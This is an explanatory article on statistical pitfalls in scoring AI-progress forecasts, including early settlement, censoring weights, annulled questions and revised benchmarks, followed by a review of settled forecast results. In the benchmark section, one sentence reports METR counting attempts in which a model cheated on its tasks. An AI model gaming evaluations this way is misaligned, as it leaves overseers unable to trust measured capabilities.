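Suppose there are 100 independent milestones, and each year AI has a 10% chance of reaching any milestone it has not reached yet. The chance of reaching one within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A perfect forecaster gives 41% to each, so the true unconditional bias is zero. After two years, AI has reached about 19 of them, and only those questions have settled, all as "yes". If an analyst scores only the settled questions, the mean forecast is 0.41 and the base rate is 1, which gives an unconditional bias of −0.59. If she counts the open questions as failures instead, the base rate is 0.19 and the bias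 is +0.22.

| Years since the forecasts | Milestones reached | Bias if only settled questions count | Bias if open questions count as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.59 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 19 | −0.59 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 27 | −0.59 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 34 | −0.59 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who scores only settled questions will keep getting an estimate of −0.59 until the deadline, when the 59 failures all settle at once.

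Real collections mix short and long deadlines, which makes the error smaller but harder to notice. Suppose the forecaster also answered 100 questions about similar milestones with a two-year deadline, and correctly gave each of them 19%. After two years, all of these have settled, 19 as "yes" and 81 as "no", and 19 of the five-year questions have settled early as "yes". The bias over the 119 settled questions is −0.09. Among these questions, events forecast at 19% happened 19% of the time and events forecast at 41% happened every time. This creates a false conditional bias too, with a linear calibration slope of 3.7 that makes the forecaster look extremely timid.

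Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Her forecasts appeared too low at every date before the last deadline had passed. He also examined 2,018 settled yes/no questions from Metaculus, collected in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, including whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann notes that Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record. A collection of AI milestones with deadlines in the 2030s would have a much larger share of questions whose deadlines had not yet passed.

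The usual protection against selecting by outcome does not work here. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by probability and averaging the outcomes in each group, which is sound when every outcome is available. In the example, all the known outcomes in the 41% group are successes because the other forecasts in that group are still open.

Direction coding does not remove the bias from early settlement. A question about whether a benchmark will remain unbeaten until 2030 can settle early only as "no", and recoding counts that outcome as faster progress. Early settlement therefore makes experts seem to have underestimated AI whichever way the question is worded. Some questions can settle early in either direction. For example, a question about whether a particular company will be first to reach a milestone settles as "yes" if that company gets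 there first and "no" if a rival does.

Forecasters may also change their answers depending on when they expect to be scored. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty if forecasters prefer earlier rewards and the score arrives when the event happens. In the five-year example, forecasters receive a score early if the event happens but must wait the full five years if it doesn't. If a forecaster values a reward 10% less for each year of delay, her best report is 47% instead of 41%. They found strong evidence of such exaggeration in data from Metaculus. This is a real upward bias in the forecasts, so it can partly hide the false downward bias that comes from scoring too soon. Survey respondents who never receive a score have no such incentive.

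### Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed

Lehmann's remedy is to select questions by deadline instead of by status. The analyst keeps every question whose deadline has passed and drops the rest, including those that have already settled as "yes". In the mixed example, this leaves the 100 two-year questions, and the estimated bias is correctly zero.

The method needs no assumption about how the chance of success changes over time, but it needs an outcome for every question past its deadline, and some of these may still be unresolved. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and the site tells users how to alert them to a late one. Because successes are usually announced and failures are not, the overdue questions may be mostly failures. An analyst should resolve them herself before calculating anything.

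The larger problem is that only short-range forecasts have resolved in a young collection. Experts who are accurate about next year may be badly wrong about the next decade, and we can't detect that from the resolved questions.

### Scoring every question at the elapsed time

The analyst can also keep all the questions and calculate the probability each forecast implied that its milestone would be reached by today. The perfect forecaster's 41% over five years corresponds to 19% over two. AI has reached 19 of the 100 milestones after two years, so the mean forecast and the base rate are both 19%.

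If the forecaster gave only one probability F for a deadline T years away, the analyst has to assume how the risk was spread over those years. With a constant yearly risk, the implied probability after t years is

1 − (1 − F)^(t/T)

Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk for a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008 and that nobody can score in full until 2038. This assumption is less plausible for AI, where many forecasters expect progress to accelerate. Suppose the true yearly chances of reaching a milestone are 2%, 5%, 10%, 14% and 18%. The chance of reaching it is then 41% over five years, but only 7% over the first two. A forecaster who knew this and gave a five-year forecast of 41% would be right, but the constant-risk formula would convert her forecast to 19% at two years and wrongly show a bias of +0.12.

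It is better to ask forecasters for the whole probability curve, or at least for several dates on it. Surveys that collect dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance provide part of the curve, which is why Levermore could score all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey after a few years.

Scoring forecasts at the elapsed time tests them only on the years that have passed. The analyst should also fix the scoring date in advance, because choosing a date just after several breakthroughs would raise the base rate.

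### Weighting the questions that have settled

A question that is still open at the time of scoring is censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the milestone has not happened yet. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know those patients survived at least until the end of the study, but not how long they will live. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with censored observations.

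Graf et al. (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, introduced a version of the Brier score for censored data. It gives more weight to outcomes that an analyst was less likely to observe. For forecasts of what will happen within t years,

weighted Brier score = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × (forecast for t years − outcome at t years)²

Let G(u) be the share of questions that the analyst could follow for at least u years. The weights are then

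- 1/G(u) for a milestone that AI reached after u years, where u is at most t
- 1/G(t) for a milestone that AI had not reached after t years
- 0 for a question still open after less than t years.

Suppose an analyst has 200 questions, each about a milestone with the same 10% yearly chance. Half of the questions opened three years ago and half opened one year ago, and she wants to score the correct three-year forecast of 27%. She could follow all of the questions for one year but only half of them for longer, so G, the share she could follow, is 1 for the first year and 0.5 after that.

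| Situation today | Questions | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reached the milestone in the first year | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| AI reached it in the second or third year | 17 | 2 | 34 |
| AI had not reached it after three years | 73 | 2 | 146 |
| Still open after one year | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted counts total 200, including 54 successes, so the estimated base rate is 27% and the bias is zero. Without the weights, 37 of the 110 settled questions (34%) are successes, and the bias is −0.07. The weighting also corrects the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.20.

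*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows why this works. A milestone that AI reaches after u years has probability G(u) of appearing in the data and counts 1/G(u) times when it does, so on average it counts once. The weighted score therefore has the same expected value as the score with no censoring. The proof requires that how long the analyst can follow a question is independent of when AI reaches the milestone. Gerds and Schumacher (2006) extended the method to cases where follow-up depends on known characteristics of the subjects, by estimating G separately for subjects with different characteristics.

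G is easy to count when opening dates alone determine the length of follow-up. When questions also drop out for other reasons, analysts usually estimate G with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of questions that remained at each successive dropout. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) describes the procedure as an ordinary survival curve with the roles of dropping out and dying swapped.

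Kvamme and Borgan also propose a simpler score for data where the length of follow-up is known for every subject, as it normally is for forecasting questions. For a forecast of t years, the analyst keeps every question that opened at least t years ago and drops the rest, whatever their outcomes. In the example, she would use the 100 older questions for the three-year forecast and all 200 for the one-year forecast. This method needs no weights and extends the rule about deadlines to any point on a forecaster's curve, but the three-year score omits the newer questions' ten early successes.

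### When the weights fail

The weights use older questions to represent newer ones, which is a mistake if the two differ. Suppose the 100 newer milestones are easier, with a 30% yearly chance, and the forecaster correctly gives them 66% over three years. After one year AI has reached 30 of them. The other 70 are still open and have no weight, so every newer question that counts is a success. The weighted frequency is 100% among the 66% forecasts and 23% among the 27% forecasts. The estimated linear calibration slope is therefore about 2, although the forecaster's true slope is 1. The unconditional bias is only −0.01, so it does not reveal the error. Keeping only the questions that opened three years ago avoids the error.

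Such differences are likely with AI. People write new questions about what systems can't do yet, so newer milestones may be harder, but faster progress may also mean they are reached sooner.

Estimating G separately for each type of question can make the weighted score worse. If the analyst's information about a question includes its opening date, she knows exactly how long she could follow it. G is then 1 up to that time and 0 after it, and the weighted score reduces to the biased score computed from settled questions only. Kvamme and Borgan found a practical example in data on music subscription cancellations. With Kaplan–Meier weights, a model that ignored customers who were still subscribed scored better at long durations than one that took them into account. Their simpler score reversed the ranking. In a worst-case simulation, the weighted score rated the wrong forecasts above the true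 probabilities.

Scores can also fail when questions drop out because success is near. The maintainers of a benchmark may retire it because AI has almost solved it, so a question about reaching a 95% score can no longer be settled, just before the answer would have been "yes". Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, simulated such links between dropping out and the event. The weighted score's errors grew as the link became stronger, and they grew especially fast once about 80% of the cases were censored. AI forecasts can come close to that level. In one 2022 tournament, 78% of the questions were still open when researchers scored them, as only 38 of 172 had settled.

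Lillelund and colleagues propose modelling the link explicitly, and their method reduced the error by 12–16% on average across 12 datasets. However, the analyst must assume the link's form and strength, and a few dozen AI questions are too few to justify those assumptions. It is more informative to resolve the missing questions both ways and see how much the answer changes.

Weighting cannot supply information about dates beyond the longest follow-up. If the oldest question opened three years ago, G(10) is zero and the weight 1/G(10) is undefined. Two experts who agree about the first three years but disagree about the tenth will get the same score. Even within the follow-up period, a few old questions can dominate the score. If the analyst could follow only 5 of 100 questions for ten years, each counts as 20. Capping the weights reduces this instability but brings back some of the bias.

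### Annulled questions and wrong verdicts

Some questions never receive an outcome. Metaculus calls a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "annulled" when events have overturned an assumption behind it, and it scores neither kind. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They estimate a rate of about 4% for 1,499 questions that their own AI system wrote, mostly on politics and economics. An expert who checked 100 of these questions found three that needed annulment, all because the data source was unavailable or had never published the required figure.

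Leaving out annulled questions is harmless if the annulment is unrelated to the outcome. Analysts can't assume this for AI, because the same companies build the systems, publish the results and sometimes change the categories, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its risk ratings in April 2025.

Judges also make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues found four errors in their sample of 100 automatic verdicts. Two were missed annulments, one was a false "yes" and one a false "no". Errors that are equally likely in both directions still distort the conditional bias. If a share e of all verdicts is wrong, events with a true frequency q appear to happen with a frequency of

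e + (1 − 2e) × q

If each verdict on whether an event happened has probability e of being wrong, the linear calibration slope is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% of verdicts wrong, events that happen 10% of the time appear to happen 14% of the time, and those that happen 90% of the time appear to happen 86%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster then has a slope of 0.9 and looks slightly overconfident.

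### Yardsticks that change after the forecast

A benchmark question can have an official answer that later turns out to be wrong, or that means something different from what forecasters expected. Several questions in the AI Digest survey for 2025 had this problem. One involved OSWorld, which tests whether AI can carry out simple tasks on a computer. The median forecast for the best score was 60%. Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The revision raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13, and would have changed the outcome of a yes/no question about reaching 70%. An update in July 2025 had also altered most of the test's tasks.

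Forecasters may have underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and a change of evaluator may have hidden the error. Their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the starting score of 24% that they saw came from OpenAI's own evaluation. The final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for the same model was 18.7%. Forecasters therefore expected a gain of 16 points, while the gain was 22 points when Epoch AI's scores are used for both start and finish. In June 2026 Epoch AI also released a corrected version of the benchmark, after finding errors in 42% of its problems.

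On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the median forecast was 88%, about seven points above the actual result of 80.9%. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. These faults probably lowered scores, but they didn't impose a strict limit of 84%, because Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised scores. The overestimate may therefore come from misjudging AI, the benchmark, or both.

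AI systems can also exceed the range that a benchmark measures reliably. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In May 2026, METR said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A question asking whether any system would exceed 24 hours by that month could therefore resolve either way. A result of "at least 16 hours" is a censored measurement, so it can settle whether a horizon exceeded 12 hours but not whether it exceeded 24.

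When a question asks how high a record will be by a certain date, some thresholds can be settled early because the record can only rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which settled "at least 3 hours" as true but left "at least 4 hours" open. An analyst who converts the forecasts into probabilities for several thresholds and scores only those already passed would repeat the error of the five-year example.

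Costa's audit records benchmark versions, corrections and measurement limits as separate dated events. An analyst should note the source of each outcome, the benchmark version the forecasters saw and the date of the measurement. If the official answer has changed, she can calculate the bias with both the old and new values.

### Settling doubtful questions both ways

Bounds require no theory of why an outcome is missing. The analyst settles all the doubtful questions as "yes", then all of them as "no", and reports both results. With N questions, y clear successes and m doubtful cases, the unconditional bias lies between

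mean forecast − (y + m)/N and mean forecast − y/N

The width of this range is m/N, so an annulment rate of 8% leaves eight percentage points of uncertainty. For the four OpenAI risk ratings, the range runs from −0.51 if persuasion counts as a rise to −0.26 if it doesn't. In the 2016 survey, Levermore's range of 7 to 15 achieved tasks also produced a range of possible biases, which included both positive and negative values.

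Settling all doubtful questions as "yes" and then all as "no" can hide uncertainty in the calibration slope. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.2 to ten questions and 0.8 to another ten, and two questions in each group are doubtful. Among the clear questions, two of the eight events given 0.2 happened, as did six of the eight given 0.8. Settling all four doubtful questions as "yes" gives frequencies of 40% and 80%, and a linear slope of 2/3. Settling all four as "no" gives 20% and 60%, and the same slope. The slope changes when the two groups are settled in opposite ways. If the doubtful events at 0.8 happened and those at 0.2 did not, the frequencies are 20% and 80% and the slope is 1. In the opposite case, they are 40% and 60% and the slope is 1/3.

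For any set of forecasts, the linear slope is highest if doubtful questions are resolved as "yes" where the forecast was above the mean and as "no" where it was below, and lowest if they are resolved the opposite way.

Bounds that allow for doubtful resolutions don't include sampling error, so the analyst has to add it. For example, a forecaster might give a mean forecast of 0.40 on 50 independent questions, of which 22 resolve "yes", 24 resolve "no" and four are doubtful. The bias in this sample is between −0.12 and −0.04, so the forecasts were too low on average however the doubtful questions are resolved. But the standard error is about 0.065, and extending the bounds by two standard errors on each side gives a range of −0.25 to +0.09, so the forecaster may have no underlying bias.

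When the range is too wide to be useful, a judge who hasn't seen the forecasts can give each doubtful outcome a probability. This gives a central estimate to report between the bounds, but it should not replace them.

### "Feasible" and "publicly achieved"

AI may be capable of a task well before anyone can prove it. The surveys by Grace and colleagues ask when a task will be feasible, even if no laboratory has built a system to do it, whereas the survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* asks about public achievement. A laboratory can build the system only after the task becomes feasible, and would announce it only after that. It may also never attempt the task.

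Judging forecasts of feasibility by public results makes experts seem too optimistic about AI. Suppose each task has a 10% chance a year of becoming feasible, and a public demonstration always follows one year later. A correct five-year forecast of feasibility is 41%. But after five years the public has seen only the tasks that were feasible after four, which is 34%, so the forecast appears to have a bias of +0.07. Moving the scoring date back by a year, as Levermore did, corrects this only if the delay is a year.

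Asking whether AI will publicly achieve a milestone makes the question easier to resolve, but it combines forecasts of capability and disclosure. An expert who gives AI an 80% chance of being capable of a task, and a laboratory a 75% chance of then publishing the result, should answer 60%. If the result appears, her score doesn't show which probability she misjudged. This problem may have affected forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the best score reached 82% against a median forecast of 62%. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI guesses that many overestimated laboratories' reluctance to report high scores. If so, the forecasts were too low at least partly because respondents misjudged disclosure rather than capability.

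### Why forecasts of general AI have no track record

Sarma and colleagues write that the field lacks settled forecasts for checking the calibration of predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human work. Most of the forecasts extend decades ahead, and they don't all concern the same event. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to use. Even after such machines exist, the forecasts about labour could remain unsettled for decades.

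The Forecasting Research Institute avoids disputes over the definition of AGI by letting its expert panel decide. For its question, AGI will exist when more than half of the panelists agree that a commercial system meets the standard. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

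A forecast of whether AGI will exist by a given date can settle early only as "yes". If the panel agreed in 2035 that AGI existed, the forecasts for 2050, 2065 and 2100 would all settle that day and appear too low. But they would count as only one outcome, however many experts and dates the survey covered.

In the meantime, forecasts can be scored on the time that has already elapsed, but this provides very little evidence. Suppose one expert's median date for AGI is 25 years away and another's is 9 years away, and both assume a constant yearly chance of AGI. The first expert gives a 97.3% chance that the coming year passes without AGI, and the second gives 92.6%. A year without AGI would therefore favour the first expert by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. After five such years, the ratio would be 1.28 to 1.

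## What settled forecasts of AI progress show about bias

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many shorter-range forecasts of AI progress have settled. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI's benchmark scores would rise. On other measures, they expected too little revenue for AI companies, but too much computing power, too many research papers and too much public concern. There is far less evidence on conditional bias, because most published results compare a single best guess with what happened.

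### What a missed median shows

Suppose the median forecast for the top score on a benchmark is 62%, and the best AI system scores 82%. The forecast was 20 points too low, but this error can't be included in a Brier score because Brier scores measure errors in probabilities.

The median implies one probability, a 50% chance that the result will be at least 62%. But a set of forecasts that are all 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and it cannot be used to estimate a calibration slope.

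If k of N results were above their median forecasts, the unconditional bias is 0.5 − k/N. This measure counts a miss of one point the same as a miss of twenty.

A forecaster's whole distribution is more useful, because the analyst can find the result's position in it. The position is the probability the forecaster gave to lower values, so it is 0.9 if she gave them 90%. A calibrated forecaster's positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. If higher values mean faster progress, an average above 0.5 shows that she underestimated AI progress. Too many positions near 0 and 1 show that her distributions were too narrow, which is equivalent to giving probabilities that are too extreme.

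### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, at positions close to 1.

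The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, whom Sarma and colleagues call superforecasters, underestimated progress the most. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

The contests are good evidence of the direction of the error in those years. But a handful of benchmarks can't show whether the forecasters also had a conditional bias, since results all far above the forecasts could come from distributions that were too low, too narrow or both.

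### The Metaculus questions scored in 2023

Open Philanthropy examined a larger and more varied set. It had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had settled clearly. The study found where each result fell in Metaculus's aggregate forecast when the question closed. It reversed the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher position always meant faster progress.

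The study found no evidence of bias when it pooled all 69 questions. It used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed share of positions below any point and the share expected from a calibrated forecaster. With 69 independent questions, this gap has to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If 60% of the results had been above their medians, for example, that 10-point gap alone would not have been significant. The test could therefore have missed moderate bias even in the pooled data.

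The pooled result also hid opposite errors:

| Type of question | Direction of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

In a regression, benchmarks differed significantly from each of the other categories, although one of the study's other checks left some doubt about the economic questions. This is a real example of how two large biases can cancel out and make a forecaster appear unbiased.

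It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated anything important about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for numerical simulations, not AI training. Several paper counts covered only about six months and may have depended more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The benchmark result is easier to interpret, but most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

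One finding relevant to conditional bias is that when the Metaculus aggregate's median was too high, the result fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five results below the median would fall below the 10th percentile. The aggregate therefore seems to have been too confident that these quantities would exceed low thresholds. This may still reflect a bias about computing power and papers rather than general overconfidence, since a distribution that is much too high also puts many results below its 10th percentile.

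Earlier Metaculus data give no clear sign of bias. Open Philanthropy found none in the 23 yes/no questions or the 11 numerical questions in the separate series from late 2019 and early 2020, whose calibration slope was too uncertain to be useful. It also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

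Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, of which 38 had settled by mid-2025. The post Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes:

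| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute's summary doesn't define the averages in the first three rows. They probably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, because a benchmark score has many possible values and any exact value is unlikely.

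If so, the outcome determined each threshold, and "at least this score" was bound to be true. An analyst therefore can't use these probabilities in a Brier score as forecasts of events that happened. She should compare them with 50%, the average a calibrated forecaster would give, rather than with 100%. For the three benchmarks, the superforecasters averaged 12% and the domain experts 30%, so both groups expected too little progress.

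Three results are a small sample, but the superforecasters' results are hard to explain by chance if the benchmarks were independent. In that case, a calibrated forecaster's three probabilities would add up to s or less with probability s³/6, for any s up to 1. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.366, and a calibrated forecaster would have a 0.8% chance of a total that low. For the domain experts, the total is 0.899 and the chance is 12%.

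The benchmarks weren't independent, because the same language models improved on all of them. If results on the benchmarks had been perfectly correlated, a calibrated forecaster would average 12% or less about 12% of the time, and 30% or less about 30% of the time. The evidence against the superforecasters' calibration therefore ranges from strong to weak, depending on how correlated the results were. Chance could explain the domain experts' errors in either case.

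### A date question that settled early

The olympiad question was different because it asked what year AI would win gold, so it was among the 38 only because AI had won. The tournament also asked when the first advanced AI would become publicly known, and the institute expects to score that question in 2030.

The superforecasters' 2.3% on the olympiad question gives an unconditional bias of −0.98 when scored alone. If the tournament had included nine other date questions with the same 2.3% probability for July 2025, and none of those events had happened, scoring all ten at that date would give a bias of only −0.08. An analyst should either score every date question at the same elapsed time or leave the olympiad question out. The average for the remaining three outcomes is still well below 50% for both groups, so the finding of underestimation doesn't depend on the olympiad question.

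The olympiad result favours the domain experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. But it is a single event, and luck affected its timing. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. With a different set of problems, AI might have first won gold in another year.

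### How the tournament's groups compared

The domain experts' averages may come from very few people. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that only 5 to 7 domain experts answered related AI questions in the tournament, compared with 14 to 19 experts of all kinds. So the 24.6% may not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore weren't pessimistic about technology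 in general.

The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well on these questions because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

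### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey tested forecasts over about a year. Its 421 respondents were not a representative sample of AI experts. According to Epoch AI, most came through X and the AI Digest newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much earlier than the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues did.

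The survey's benchmark and revenue questions have an advantage over the tournament's olympiad question because they all asked for values at the end of 2025, so they entered the results whether AI had advanced quickly or slowly.

The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the results, with one large miss on Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks. Comparing the forecast gains with the actual gains gives a less favourable picture:

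| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

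The starting scores include results that OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, after the survey had opened, so some respondents had seen lower starting scores. The actual gain on SWE-bench Verified was little more than half the gain implied by the median forecast, while the gain on Cybench was three quarters larger than forecast.

Four of the five results were above their medians, which gives an unconditional bias of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.30. If the forecasts were calibrated and the benchmarks independent, four or more results would be above their medians 19% of the time. This measure ignores the size of each miss, so the two smallest count as much as the one on Cybench, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of that benchmark's seven tasks. These results don't establish a general bias in forecasts of 2025 benchmarks.

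Forecasts of the best FrontierMath score depended heavily on when they were made. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 who answered afterwards. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The nearly perfect overall median of 40% therefore combined earlier forecasts that were typically too low with later ones that were typically too high.

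### What the survey's intervals show about conditional bias

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which offer a rare look at their conditional bias. Suppose each interval leaves 10% on either side. The forecaster then gives a 90% chance to a result above the lower end and a 10% chance to a result above the upper end. The two probabilities differ by 0.8, and the frequencies of the two events differ by exactly the share of results that fall inside the intervals. Therefore

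linear calibration slope = share of results inside the intervals / 0.8

Epoch AI lists how many intervals contained the result for each question. Adding them up gives these slopes:

| Questions | Intervals | Share containing the result | Linear slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 684 | 81% | 1.02 |
| Revenue and public concern | 222 | 65% | 0.82 |
| All seven | 906 | 77% | 0.97 |

The benchmark intervals were about the right width. For revenue and public concern, the slope below 1 suggests that respondents were overconfident, especially about revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

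However, the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes. If a result falls near the middle of most people's intervals, coverage will be high even when those intervals are much too narrow for the next question. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave an interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The slope also describes individual respondents and may not hold for the group's median.

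### Revenue and public concern

The survey's largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year.

Part of the error came from the survey. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying this factor to the corrected figure gives $21.8 billion, which closes about two fifths of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

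Respondents might also have thought that the question asked for total revenue during 2025, which would have been lower. Epoch AI read their 33 explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. The others were too vague to tell, so this misunderstanding can't be ruled out, but it probably doesn't explain most of the miss.

Forecasters instead overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The forecast was more than three times the result, although the gap was under two percentage points and many forecasters seem to have picked a round number. The question is also a doubtful measure of AI progress, because AI can advance quickly while voters worry more about other things.

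The three OpenAI risk ratings that settled all rose, so those forecasts were too low as well, but they provide very little evidence.

### Individuals can differ from the group

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, finished third in the survey, but her benchmark errors were mostly in the opposite direction from the group's. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She reports in her scorecard on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Like the group, she underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion.

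Cotra contrasts this with the conventional view that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. She suspects she made those more common errors in earlier years, but she didn't record clear predictions then. She also thinks the outdated revenue figure she started from explains much of her miss.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, an organisation that publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, also ranked high. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress, and Jonas Vollmer overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. All three did well on Cybench compared with other respondents. So even among forecasters who expected fast progress, the direction of the error depended on the benchmark.

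Beliefs about the long run made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on settled questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. We therefore can't use a good record over one to three years to judge whose forecasts for later decades to trust.

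### Early signs from the expert panel

In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

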